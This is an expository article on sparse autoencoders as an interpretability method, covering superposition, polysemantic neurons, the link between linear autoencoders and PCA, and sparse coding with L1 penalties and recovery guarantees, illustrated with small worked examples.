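# Sparse autoencoders as a tool for finding features in neural networks

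## Activations, features and the difficulty of reading single neurons

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It learns a long list of patterns and rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that each pattern corresponds to something the larger network represents, such as French text or a mention of a dog. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Researchers use it because the larger network's individual neurons seldom have a meaning that a person can state.

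### Layers, neurons and the residual stream

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and usually passes each sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is one position in the layer's output, and its activation is the number there for a given input. The list of all the layer's activations is its activation vector. A layer of four neurons might produce (0, 2.1, 0, 0.7) for one input and (1.3, 0, 0, 0.7) for another.

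Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer they hold one activation vector per token. Most of them are transformers, an architecture whose layers add to a running vector instead of replacing it. That running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write a layer as two additions (leaving out a rescaling step):

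h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention block moves information between tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. It expands the token's vector into a much wider list of neurons, applies a nonlinear function and writes the result back to the residual stream. At any depth, the residual stream equals the token's starting vector plus everything the blocks have written so far.

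### A property as a direction

If a residual stream had only two dimensions, French text might push its vector along the direction (0.6, 0.8). A clearly French passage might give (3, 4), which is five times that direction. The dot product of the vector and the direction, found by multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding the results, recovers this strength: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.

Suppose that a mention of a dog pushes the vector along (0.8, −0.6), and that an English sentence about a dog gives (3, −2.25). The first coordinate is 3 for both this sentence and the earlier French one, so it can't be used to distinguish French text from text about a dog. The dot product with the French direction can, because it is 5 for the French sentence and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × (−2.25) = 0 for the English one. A French sentence about a dog gives the sum of the two vectors, (6, 1.75), and its dot products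 with the French and dog directions are 5 and 3.75, the original strengths.

The linear representation hypothesis extends this picture to real networks. In the form that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give, an activation vector is approximately a sum of fixed directions, each scaled by how strongly its property is present in the input:

h ≈ s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + s₃d₃ + …

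Here the d's are the directions, which are the same for every input, and the s's are the strengths, which vary by input. The properties may be complicated functions of the text, because only the last step, from strengths to activation vector, has to be linear.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic and Harvard, gives a reason to expect networks to store properties as directions. Each layer begins with weighted sums, so a neuron can pick out a property stored this way in a single step. The paper also cites a well-known result on word embeddings, the vectors that represent words: the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". Barez and colleagues find support for a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts are directions, but substantial evidence against a strong version, that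 all are. This evidence includes features that a single direction cannot represent.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Elhage and colleagues tried three more precise definitions and were not fully satisfied with any. The first, any function of the input, makes "cat plus car" as much a feature as "cat". The second, properties that people understand, excludes anything a protein-folding network may have discovered that chemists have not. They loosely settled on the third, properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but acknowledged that it is slightly circular.

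### Polysemantic neurons

If feature directions lay along the coordinate axes, we could read a network by labelling its neurons. There is no reason to expect this in the residual stream, because we could rotate every vector in it and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, which would change the coordinates without changing what the network computes. In an MLP's hidden layer, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' axes special. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. Some neurons in layers with a privileged basis have one clear meaning, such as the curve detectors in the image-recognition network InceptionV1, but Elhage and colleagues found that these neurons were rare in large language models.

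Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of neurons in vision models that fire for both poetry and dice. The post also reports that when the language model GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2, only 5,203 of the explanations, under 2%, captured more than half of the variation in the neuron's activity. That figure reflects GPT-4's skill at explaining neurons as well as the nature of the neurons.

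Looking at what makes a neuron fire can also make the neuron seem more meaningful than it is. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues, in which the inputs that most strongly activated random directions showed coherent patterns about as often as those that most strongly activated trained neurons. Barez and colleagues therefore call a neuron polysemantic only if it responds to two concepts and changing its activation also changes the network's behaviour with respect to both.

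Neurons may be polysemantic only because the feature directions sit at an angle to the axes. In the two-dimensional example, the French and dog directions are perpendicular, but each coordinate responds to both properties. Rotating the axes to line up with the two directions would fix this. A different explanation, in which the problem is harder to fix, led to sparse autoencoders.

### Superposition

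Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap slightly. A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit grows exponentially with m. The Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues reproduce, implies that any 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions must include a pair whose dot product is at least about 0.03 in size, where 1 means identical or exactly opposite.

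Overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the readings for its neighbours also change. Shi and colleagues give an example with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that any two have a dot product of −0.5. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, which recovers the original strengths exactly. But if all three features are active at equal strength, the directions cancel and the activation vector is (0, 0), the same as when no feature is active, so no method can distinguish the two cases from that vector.

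Superposition depends on sparsity, which means that each feature is absent from most inputs. For instance, most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King, an example from Elhage and colleagues. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the regime as one with far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than total features.

### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary training would produce such an arrangement, and they used networks small enough to inspect completely. The input x is a list of n numbers, each standing for one feature. A feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the n features into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then tries to get them back:

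h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction for one feature. The second line takes the dot product of h with every direction, adds an adjustable constant b (the bias) and applies the ReLU. Training minimises Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², the squared error on each feature weighted by an importance Iᵢ. As Elhage and colleagues remark, this set-up is also an autoencoder. It compresses known features into the vector h, whereas a sparse autoencoder starts from h and is used to find the features.

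One experiment used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 30% less important than the one before. A version without the ReLU kept the five most important features at every level of sparsity and dropped the rest. The ReLU version did the same when the features were dense (usually present). As the features became sparser, it stored more than five, starting with the less important ones, which it arranged in pairs pointing in opposite directions. At high sparsity, no feature had a dimension to itself. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

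In a smaller case, the network had two dimensions for five features. When the features were dense, it stored two of them at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

The mathematics behind this is a trade between two costs. For the network without a ReLU, the training error behaves like

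Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and ‖Wᵢ‖ its length. The first sum falls as the network represents more features, because a represented feature has a direction of length 1 and an ignored one has length 0. The second sum is interference, and it rises with every overlap. Without a ReLU it never pays to store more features than there are dimensions.

For inputs on which a single feature is active at full strength, the ReLU changes the second sum, the interference term, to Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)². A negative overlap then adds no error, which explains the opposed pairs, and a slightly negative bias also cancels small positive overlaps. When features are very sparse, almost every input with any active feature has only one, so these single-feature inputs largely determine the training error.

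Shi and colleagues calculated the error in the simplest case, where two features that are either present or absent share one dimension, one pushing it up and the other pushing it down. If each is present with probability p, the code fails only when both are present, and its total expected error is 2p². Keeping one feature and always guessing "absent" for the other gives an expected error of p. Sharing has the lower error whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.1, for example, the error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 without. The nonlinearity is essential because a purely linear readout never explains more than half of the variation in either feature, however rare they are.

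### What the toy model leaves open

The experiment shows that training can produce superposition in a neural network. It cannot show that this happens in large language models, because the experimenters made the features sparse and more numerous than the dimensions, and trained the network directly to recover each one. A language model is trained to predict the next token, and nobody has a list of its features to compare with its number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

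Polysemantic neurons also do not prove that a network uses superposition, because they can have other causes. One is the rotated axes described above. Barez and colleagues also cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature. They add that methods such as sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even without superposition, so the success of these methods does not prove that superposition is present. According to Shi and colleagues, no one has measured how much each proposed cause of polysemantic neurons contributes in a trained model.

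Some researchers now dispute the premise. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued in an October 2026 essay that superposition did not cause the classic polysemantic neurons. thezvi quotes the essay at length in *I Can See Everything*.

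### The recovery problem

A researcher can run text through a trained network and record as many activation vectors h as storage allows. If each vector is a weighted sum of a few directions out of many, the researcher still doesn't know the directions, how many there are, or their strengths on each input.

Mathematicians had already worked on both parts of this problem. Compressed sensing recovers the strengths when the directions are known and few are active at once, and dictionary learning estimates the directions as well. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) recounts how AI safety researchers adopted these ideas while studying superposition, and how that work led to sparse autoencoders.

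Accurate reconstruction alone does not identify the directions. The vector (3, 4) equals 5 × (0.6, 0.8), but it also equals 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1). The reason to prefer the first description becomes clear only across many inputs, where French text and sentences about dogs each need one active direction instead of two. Preferring fewer active directions therefore selects the French and dog directions, but this preference is justified only to the extent that the network's features are sparse.

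A sparse autoencoder produces its own list of directions and, for each input, its own set of strengths. Each unit of this code is called a latent. Latents are parts of the autoencoder that someone chose to include, whereas a feature is something the studied network represents, whether or not any autoencoder has found it. A latent may match a feature, cover part of one, blend several, or correspond to nothing the network uses. Shi and colleagues note that an autoencoder can score well on common evaluations while splitting one feature over several latents. In the two-dimensional example, a reader could check a latent against (0.6, 0.8) because the example specified the true direction. The true directions in a language model are unknown, so only indirect evidence can support the claim that a latent matches a feature.

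## The narrow bottleneck and its link to principal component analysis

The sparse autoencoder is a variant of the autoencoder, an older network used mainly to describe data with fewer numbers. The original autoencoder also has an encoder, a code and a decoder, and mathematicians have worked out exactly what its simplest version learns. Their result shows how a code can reconstruct data as well as possible without revealing the directions that make up the data.

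### Encoder, code and decoder

An autoencoder is a network that learns to output a copy of its own input. Let the input x be a list of m numbers, such as the 784 pixel values of a small image. The encoder turns x into a shorter list z of k numbers, the code. The decoder turns the code back into a list of m numbers, the reconstruction x̂. In the simplest version, both steps are weighted sums:

z = Ex

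x̂ = Dz = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_k d_k

E and D are matrices of adjustable weights, and the d's are the columns of D. Each unit of the code therefore adds one fixed direction to the reconstruction in an amount that varies by input. Under the linear representation hypothesis, activation vectors are sums of the same form, but the reconstruction here uses fewer directions than the input has dimensions.

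The error on one input is ‖x − x̂‖², the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. If x is (3, 4, 1) and x̂ is (3, 3, 3), the error is 0 + 1 + 4 = 5. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts each one slightly in the direction that lowers the average error over the data. Nobody has to supply correct answers, because the input is also the target. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, describe this as a simple trick for doing without a teacher.

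If k equalled m, E and D could both be the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged, and the error would be zero. When k is smaller than m, the code is called a bottleneck, and a linear encoder has to give some different inputs the same code. For example, an encoder that keeps only the first two of three coordinates turns both (3, 4, 1) and (3, 4, 9) into (3, 4), so the decoder returns the same reconstruction for both. The average error is lowest when the differences lost in this way are the ones that contribute least to the variation in the data.

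### The encoder problem

In the mid-1980s, researchers used bottlenecks to test learning algorithms. Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A learning algorithm for Boltzmann machines*, studied networks whose units switch on or off at random, with probabilities that depend on weighted signals from other units. In their "encoder problem", two groups of v units could communicate only through a smaller group of h hidden units. Exactly one unit in each group was supposed to be on at a time, and the network had to learn to turn on matching units in the two groups.

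To pass v states through h on/off hidden units, a network needs a different hidden pattern for each state. The units have 2ʰ patterns, so h must be at least log₂ v. Ackley and colleagues chose this problem because the best solution is clear but not easy for a network to discover. With four states and two hidden units, all 250 runs succeeded, after a median of 110 learning cycles. With eight states and three hidden units, 16 of 20 runs found all eight codes, and the other four found seven. A larger network, with 40 states and 10 hidden units, had almost twice as many hidden units as it needed and reached 98.6% accuracy.

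*Learning Internal Representations* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) applied backpropagation to the problem. This method works backwards from the output error to calculate how to change each weight, and neural networks still learn this way. One of the paper's networks had eight inputs, three hidden units and eight outputs that had to repeat the inputs, which makes it an autoencoder in the modern sense. It solved the problem, but its code was not purely binary, because some hidden units took the value 0.5 for some patterns.

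The binary solutions show how a narrow code affects its individual units. If two on/off units must distinguish four states, they have to use the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11, so each unit is on for two of the states. With eight states and three units, each unit is on for four. The states that turn on the same unit need not have anything in common. Like a digit in a binary number, the unit identifies a state only in combination with the others, so someone who examined it alone would call it polysemantic. Any set of distinct codes solved the test problem, so this was not a defect for that purpose.

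### The best linear code

Engineers also considered using this kind of network to compress data. Bourlard and Kamp (1988) discussed this use in *Auto-association by multilayer perceptrons and singular value decomposition* and connected the network to standard matrix methods. Like Baldi and Hornik, they showed that a linear autoencoder with a narrow code does essentially the same thing as principal component analysis (PCA), a much older statistical technique.

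PCA first subtracts the average from the data to centre them on zero. It then finds the direction u₁ along which the data vary most, the direction u₂ perpendicular to u₁ along which they vary most, and so on. The dot products of a centred input with these principal directions are its principal components, and v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … are their variances across the data. To summarise each input with k numbers, one keeps its first k components.

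A geometric argument links the autoencoder to principal component analysis. Suppose the data are centred. Whatever the encoder does, the reconstruction is a weighted sum of the k columns of D, so it lies in a subspace of at most k dimensions. For k = 1 this is a line through the origin, and for k = 2 it is a plane.

Within a given subspace, the point closest to x is the foot of the perpendicular from x, written Px. Going from x to Px is a linear operation, so a linear encoder can produce the right code for it. The perpendicular creates a right-angled triangle, and Pythagoras's theorem gives

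‖x‖² = ‖Px‖² + ‖x − Px‖²

The left side depends only on the data, and the last term is the reconstruction error. Minimising the average error is therefore the same as maximising the average of ‖Px‖², which is the variance that the subspace retains.

How much a subspace retains depends on how it lies relative to the principal directions. Let pᵢ be the squared length of Puᵢ, which is 1 if the direction uᵢ lies inside the subspace and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. Because the principal components are uncorrelated with each other, the retained variance is

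v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + … + v_m p_m

For a k-dimensional subspace, the p's add up to k and none can exceed 1. The sum of the variances weighted by p is therefore largest when p is 1 for the k largest variances and 0 for the rest. This means the best subspace contains the first k principal directions, and its average error is the sum of the variances left out. If the variances are 9, 4 and 1, a two-unit code has an average error of 1, about 7% of the total variance.

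Baldi and Hornik also proved that, when the variances are positive and all different, the error has no local minima worse than the global minimum. Every other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle point, where some small change to the weights would lower the error.

Bourlard and Kamp showed that making the encoder nonlinear does not help as long as the decoder remains linear, because the reconstruction still lies in a k-dimensional subspace and a linear encoder already reaches the best point in it. A network with nonlinear hidden units can at most approximate this solution, by keeping the inputs to those units so small that the nonlinear function is almost a straight line. In a test on 60 speech vectors of 16 numbers each, Bourlard and Kamp gave a five-unit network the weights calculated by the matrix method. Backpropagation could not lower the error from there, and it always ended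 with a higher error when it started from random weights.

The toy network of Elhage and colleagues, described in the previous section, stored more features than its narrow code had dimensions. This is consistent with the result because the network applies a ReLU after the decoder's weighted sums, so its reconstructions need not lie in a flat subspace.

### Why the axes of the code are arbitrary

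The argument determines the best subspace, but it does not determine the directions that the individual code units represent. Take any invertible k × k matrix G, apply it to the code, and undo it in the decoder:

(DG⁻¹)(GE)x = DEx

The new encoder is GE and the new decoder is DG⁻¹. The reconstructions and errors are the same as before, but the code units have changed.

Suppose an input has the code (2, 1), so its reconstruction is 2d₁ + d₂. If we replace the first code unit with the sum of the two units, the code becomes (3, 1). If we also replace the second decoder direction with d₂ − d₁, the reconstruction is 3d₁ + (d₂ − d₁), which is still 2d₁ + d₂.

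Baldi and Hornik expected gradient descent, the step-by-step training described above, to arrive at a G that looks "random". They thought this was why earlier researchers had not noticed the connection with PCA, and why the variance in trained networks seemed to be spread evenly over the hidden units, whereas PCA would have concentrated most of it in the first few.

Thirty years later, Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, investigated a report that seemed to conflict with this. Another researcher had recovered the principal directions themselves from a trained linear autoencoder. Kunin and colleagues looked at the code and found that the training had included an L2 penalty, an extra cost proportional to the sum of all the squared weights:

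average error + λ(‖E‖² + ‖D‖²)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, which applies to the weights and not to the values in the code. In the simplest case, with one input number and one code unit, an encoder weight of 4 and a decoder weight of ¼ reconstruct the input exactly, as do two weights of 1. But the squared weights add up to about 16 in the first case and 2 in the second. The penalty therefore removes the freedom to stretch the code in the encoder and shrink it back in the decoder.

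The code can still be rotated or reflected, because reversing this in the decoder leaves the sum of squares unchanged. Kunin and colleagues proved that no other freedom remains when the variances are all different. Individual code units can therefore still be mixtures of principal components. However, the decoder's columns are now a rotated set of principal directions, each slightly shortened, and singular value decomposition, a standard computation, can separate the rotation from the directions. Kunin and colleagues tested this with nine code units on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The directions they extracted from the decoder matched the principal directions, up to sign, only when they had trained with the penalty.

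The penalty also makes the reconstruction less accurate. It scales the part of the reconstruction along the i-th principal direction by 1 − λ/vᵢ, and it removes any direction whose variance is below λ.

Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, removed the remaining freedom to rotate the code by giving each code unit a penalty of a different strength, which makes the total loss depend on the rotation. They proved that every local minimum of this loss is a global minimum, where each code unit represents a single principal component and units with lighter penalties represent components with larger variance.

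Gradient descent reaches this minimum very slowly. In experiments by Bao and colleagues, the network soon found the right subspace, and the reconstruction error fell quickly. The code then took much longer to rotate onto the right axes, and their analysis indicates that the problem gets worse as the number of code units grows. The error barely changes during this rotation, so the error alone does not reveal whether the units have reached the right axes. Bao and colleagues sped up the process with a new training rule that explicitly rotates the code.

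These methods can make the axes of the code unique, but the axes they select are the principal directions, which are perpendicular by definition and which PCA chooses only for their variance. The directions that generated the data may be neither perpendicular nor the ones along which the data varies most.

### Nonlinear autoencoders

A flat subspace can be a poor fit for curved data. A single number, the angle, is enough to locate a point on a circle, but the best straight line through the centre loses half the variance. The decoder must be nonlinear as well to follow the curve.

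Mark Kramer extended principal component analysis to nonlinear relationships in *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis Using Autoassociative Neural Networks* (1991) by placing an additional nonlinear layer on each side of the bottleneck. Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov used more layers in *Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks* (2006). Their encoder for 784-pixel images of handwritten digits had layers of 1,000, 500, 250 and finally 30 units, and the decoder had the same layers in reverse. They first trained neighbouring layers in pairs to find good starting weights and then trained the whole network with backpropagation. The 30-number code gave a lower reconstruction error than the first 30 principal components.

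Nonlinear layers also allow a wider range of equally accurate codes. In a linear autoencoder, the decoder can undo any invertible matrix applied to the code. If the encoder and decoder are both flexible enough, the decoder can also undo a curved distortion of the code.

A single nonlinear unit can also carry several unrelated patterns at different levels of activation. Rumelhart and colleagues built a network in which four patterns had to pass through one hidden unit. The network learned to give the unit a different value for each pattern, and later layers turned these values back into four separate outputs. The researchers note that the same method could in principle work for any number of patterns, although learning becomes harder as the differences between the values shrink.

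### Three directions in a plane

A small example makes it possible to compare the code with the directions that generated the data. Take the three directions from the earlier example of interference, 120 degrees apart in a plane:

d₁ = (1, 0)

d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)

d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each input is one of these three directions, chosen with equal probability and multiplied by a strength drawn from the same distribution for all three. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the strength always be 1, so the only possible inputs are the three vectors above. They add up to zero, so the data are already centred.

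The variance along the horizontal axis is the average of 1², (−0.5)² and (−0.5)², which is 0.5. Along the vertical axis it is the average of 0, 0.75 and 0.75, which is also 0.5. Because the two variances are equal and the coordinates are uncorrelated, the variance is 0.5 along every direction in the plane. Any pair of perpendicular axes is therefore an equally valid PCA solution.

A linear autoencoder with one code unit reconstructs every input as a point on a single line. The table compares a line along d₁ with one perpendicular to it.

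| Input | Code, line along d₁ | Squared error | Code, perpendicular line | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| d₂ | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| d₃ | −0.5 | 0.75 | −0.87 | 0.25 |
| Average | | 0.5 | | 0.5 |

The total variance is 1, and every line through the origin loses half of it, so the average error is the same for both lines even though their codes are quite different. The line along d₁ reconstructs d₁ perfectly but gives the other two directions the same code. The perpendicular line gives all three directions different codes but reconstructs none of them exactly.

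With two code units, the error is zero, because the code has as many dimensions as the plane. The decoder can use any two directions that do not lie on the same line, so the data do not determine a particular pair. Whichever pair it uses, each linear code unit responds to at least two of the three directions. A unit that responded to only one would need weights perpendicular to the other two, and the only vector in the plane perpendicular to both is zero.

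The penalties of Kunin and colleagues and of Bao and colleagues do not help here, because their results require the variances to be different. In this example, rotating the principal axes changes neither the error nor the penalty. One also cannot recover the three directions from the variances and correlations, which are exactly the same for points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. A linear autoencoder trained on squared error uses no other information about centred data.

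Unequal variances would give PCA definite axes, but these might not match the feature directions. Suppose that d₁ is active half the time and d₂ and d₃ are each active a quarter of the time. After centring, the variance is about 0.56 along d₁ and 0.38 along the perpendicular direction. The first principal direction therefore lies along d₁, but the second lies exactly between d₂ and the opposite of d₃.

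A nonlinear decoder improves the compression but does not solve this problem. The encoder could map the three inputs to −1, 0 and 1, and the decoder could map each value back to the correct vector. The error would then be zero, whereas the best linear unit loses half the variance, but a single unit would still represent all three directions.

An autoencoder can therefore compress the data well without finding the underlying directions. These data differ from points on a circle because every input lies along one of just three directions. A code with three units, only one of them active at a time, could describe each input by the direction that produced it, which is the idea behind a sparse code.

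## From a narrow code to a wide, sparse one

A sparse code allows only a few units to be nonzero on any one input, instead of limiting the total number of units. It can therefore be overcomplete, meaning that it has more units than the input has dimensions. The extra units leave room for each direction in the data to have its own unit, and the limit on nonzero units favours codes that use them this way.

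### A wide code can copy its input

Widening the code is not enough to make an autoencoder find features. A code at least as wide as its input can copy it, leaving any extra units at zero. Copying gives zero error on every possible input, including random noise, so the error carries no information about the data. Copying is still possible with a ReLU in the encoder, but it takes more units. Any number x equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), so 2m non-negative units can represent any list of m numbers. In the lecture notes *Sparse autoencoder*, Ng (2011) explains that copying is trivial to learn and that an autoencoder discovers structure only under some constraint, such as a small number of hidden units or a limit on their activity.

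A wide code is also ambiguous when the decoder is fixed. The three directions in the plane from the previous section sum to zero, so the codes (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 1) and (3, 2, 2) all reconstruct d₁ exactly. With more directions than dimensions, every vector has infinitely many codes. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad) reviews the mathematics of choosing the code with the fewest nonzero entries, which for d₁ is (1, 0, 0).

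### Sparse coding of natural images

Sparse coding looks for a set of directions that gives such short descriptions across a whole body of data. Its best-known early use was in neuroscience. Simple cells in the visual cortex of mammals respond to edges at a particular position, orientation and scale, and Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether a sparse description of natural scenes would produce the same pattern. They wrote a patch of an image as a weighted sum of small images φ, called basis functions:

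I ≈ a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + a₃φ₃ + …

This has the same form as an autoencoder's decoder, with the coefficients a as the code. They then minimised

Σ (I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term is the squared error over all the pixels. In the second, S is a penalty that is higher when activity is spread over many coefficients than when it is concentrated in a few. σ sets the scale, and λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Olshausen and Field tried −e^(−x²), log(1 + x²) and |x| for S and got similar results.

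Training alternated between two steps. For each patch, the algorithm held the basis functions fixed and searched for the coefficients with the lowest total loss. After every 100 patches, it adjusted each basis function slightly to reduce the average loss. It also rescaled the basis functions to keep the coefficients' variances equal. Without such a rule, the coefficients could shrink while the basis functions grew, which would lower the sparsity penalty without changing the reconstruction.

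The data came from ten photographs of nature in the American Northwest, cut into patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The 192 basis functions started random and settled after about 400,000 patches. Most had become small, edge-like patterns, each with one position, orientation and scale, much like the patterns that simple cells respond to.

Principal component analysis of similar patches gave patterns that spread over the whole patch. The method uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, so it cannot capture an edge, which involves many pixels at once. Olshausen and Field point out that its components look the same for random noise with the same balance of coarse and fine detail as the photographs.

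The true components of a photograph are unknown, so Olshausen and Field also tested the algorithm on artificial images built from known components. It recovered those components, even when they overlapped. This is direct evidence that sparse coding can find the directions behind a data set, but the artificial images were designed to be sparse.

With 192 functions for 256 pixels, the code in this experiment was narrower than the raw patch. Olshausen and Field (1997) examined wider codes in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*. In these codes the basis functions overlap, and with the sparsity penalty, only those needed for a given input become active. The coefficients are no longer a purely linear function of the image, because whether one basis function is needed depends on which others are active.

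### Counting active units and the L1 penalty

The most direct measure of sparsity is L0, the number of nonzero entries in the code, but it is very hard to minimise. If a dictionary has 1,000 directions and an input needs ten of them, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of ten to check. *Exact reconstruction of gene regulatory networks using compressive sensing* notes that the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the dictionary grows. Gradient descent doesn't help, because L0 stays the same when a coefficient falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

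The usual substitute is L1, the sum of the absolute values of the code. For the vector (3, 4) from the first section, L1 is 5 when the code uses the French direction and 3 + 4 = 7 when it uses the coordinate axes. Minimizing L1 therefore selects the code that also has the lower L0. The sum of squares would not distinguish the two codes, because 3² + 4² and 5² are both 25.

L1 also produces exact zeros. Consider a single direction of length 1, and let r be its dot product with the input. Minimising ½(r − z)² + λz over non-negative values of z gives

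z = ReLU(r − λ)

With λ = 0.5, a reading of 0.3 becomes 0 and a reading of 5 becomes 4.5. A squared penalty, ½λz², would instead give r/(1 + λ), which is smaller than r but zero only when r is zero. The main drawback of L1 is that it also lowers the coefficients that ought to be active, as it does here in reducing 5 to 4.5.

For a fixed dictionary, the squared error plus an L1 penalty is a convex function of the code. Every local minimum is therefore a global minimum, so standard algorithms can solve the problem. Showing that the solution is also the sparsest code requires a separate argument.

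### A guarantee for known dictionaries

Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, studied this question for a given dictionary. The guarantees depend on how much its directions overlap. If all of them have length 1, the mutual coherence μ is the largest dot product, ignoring sign, between any two different directions. It is 0 for perpendicular directions and 0.5 for the three directions in the plane. *Multiple Suboptimal Solutions for Prediction Rules in Gene Expression Data*, a paper about breast cancer, reproduces a theorem by Elad: a code that reconstructs the vector exactly is the sparsest possible if its number of nonzero entries is less than

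(1 + 1/μ)/2

With μ = 0.1 the limit is 5.5, so any exact code with five or fewer active units is the sparsest one.

To prove this, suppose two different codes give the same vector, and let c be the difference between them. The directions weighted by c add up to zero. Let n be the number of nonzero entries in c, and let cᵢ be the largest in absolute value. Taking the dot product of this sum with dᵢ shows that cᵢ is cancelled by n − 1 other terms, each of size at most μ|cᵢ|. This requires (n − 1)μ to be at least 1, so n is at least 1 + 1/μ. The two codes therefore have at least 1 + 1/μ nonzero entries between them, so if one has fewer than half that number, the other has more than half.

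*Double-Layer Compressive Sensing Based Efficient DOA Estimation in WSAN*, a paper on locating signal sources with sensor networks, gives the same limit and adds that, within that limit, minimising L1 finds the same code as minimising L0. The code can therefore be found efficiently, without checking every combination.

The theorem assumes a known dictionary, but the dictionary of a trained network is unknown. The theorem does not show that an algorithm that learns directions and codes together will find the right ones.

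The limit is also strict compared with the codes used in practice. The first section gave 0.03 as the lowest possible coherence for 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, which allows at most 17 active units. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports that sparse autoencoders trained on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet averaged fewer than 300 active latents per token, so the average could have been close to 300. To guarantee a code with 300 active units, μ would have to be below 1/599. By the same bound that gave 0.03, the roughly one million directions in the paper's smallest dictionary could have a coherence that low only in a space of more than 260,000 dimensions, whereas the residual streams of language models typically have thousands.

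The theorem covers the worst case, so recovery may still succeed beyond its limit. For some families of dictionaries, *Exact reconstruction of gene regulatory networks* gives a milder condition, requiring the number of dimensions to grow only in proportion to s log n, where s of the n units are active. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, note that finding sparse codes is generally unstable when the vector is noisy, but show that it can be stable if the code is sparse enough and the dictionary has a favourable structure.

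### The three directions recovered

The example of three directions in a plane is simple enough to solve without knowing the dictionary. Each input is still one of the directions multiplied by a positive strength. The code now has three non-negative latents, and every decoder direction must have length 1.

Rotating the correct dictionary shows the effect of the sparsity penalty. Every dictionary in the table reconstructs all three directions exactly, and within each dictionary the penalty is the same for all three by symmetry.

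| Rotation of the dictionary | Sparsest code for d₁ | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 10° | (1.09, 0, 0.20) | 2 | 1.29 |
| 30° | (1.15, 0, 0.58) | 2 | 1.73 |
| 60° | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |

Both L0 and L1 are lowest for the correct dictionary. L0 jumps from 1 to 2 at the smallest rotation and then stays at 2, while L1 rises gradually, so gradient descent can recover the correct dictionary by reducing L1.

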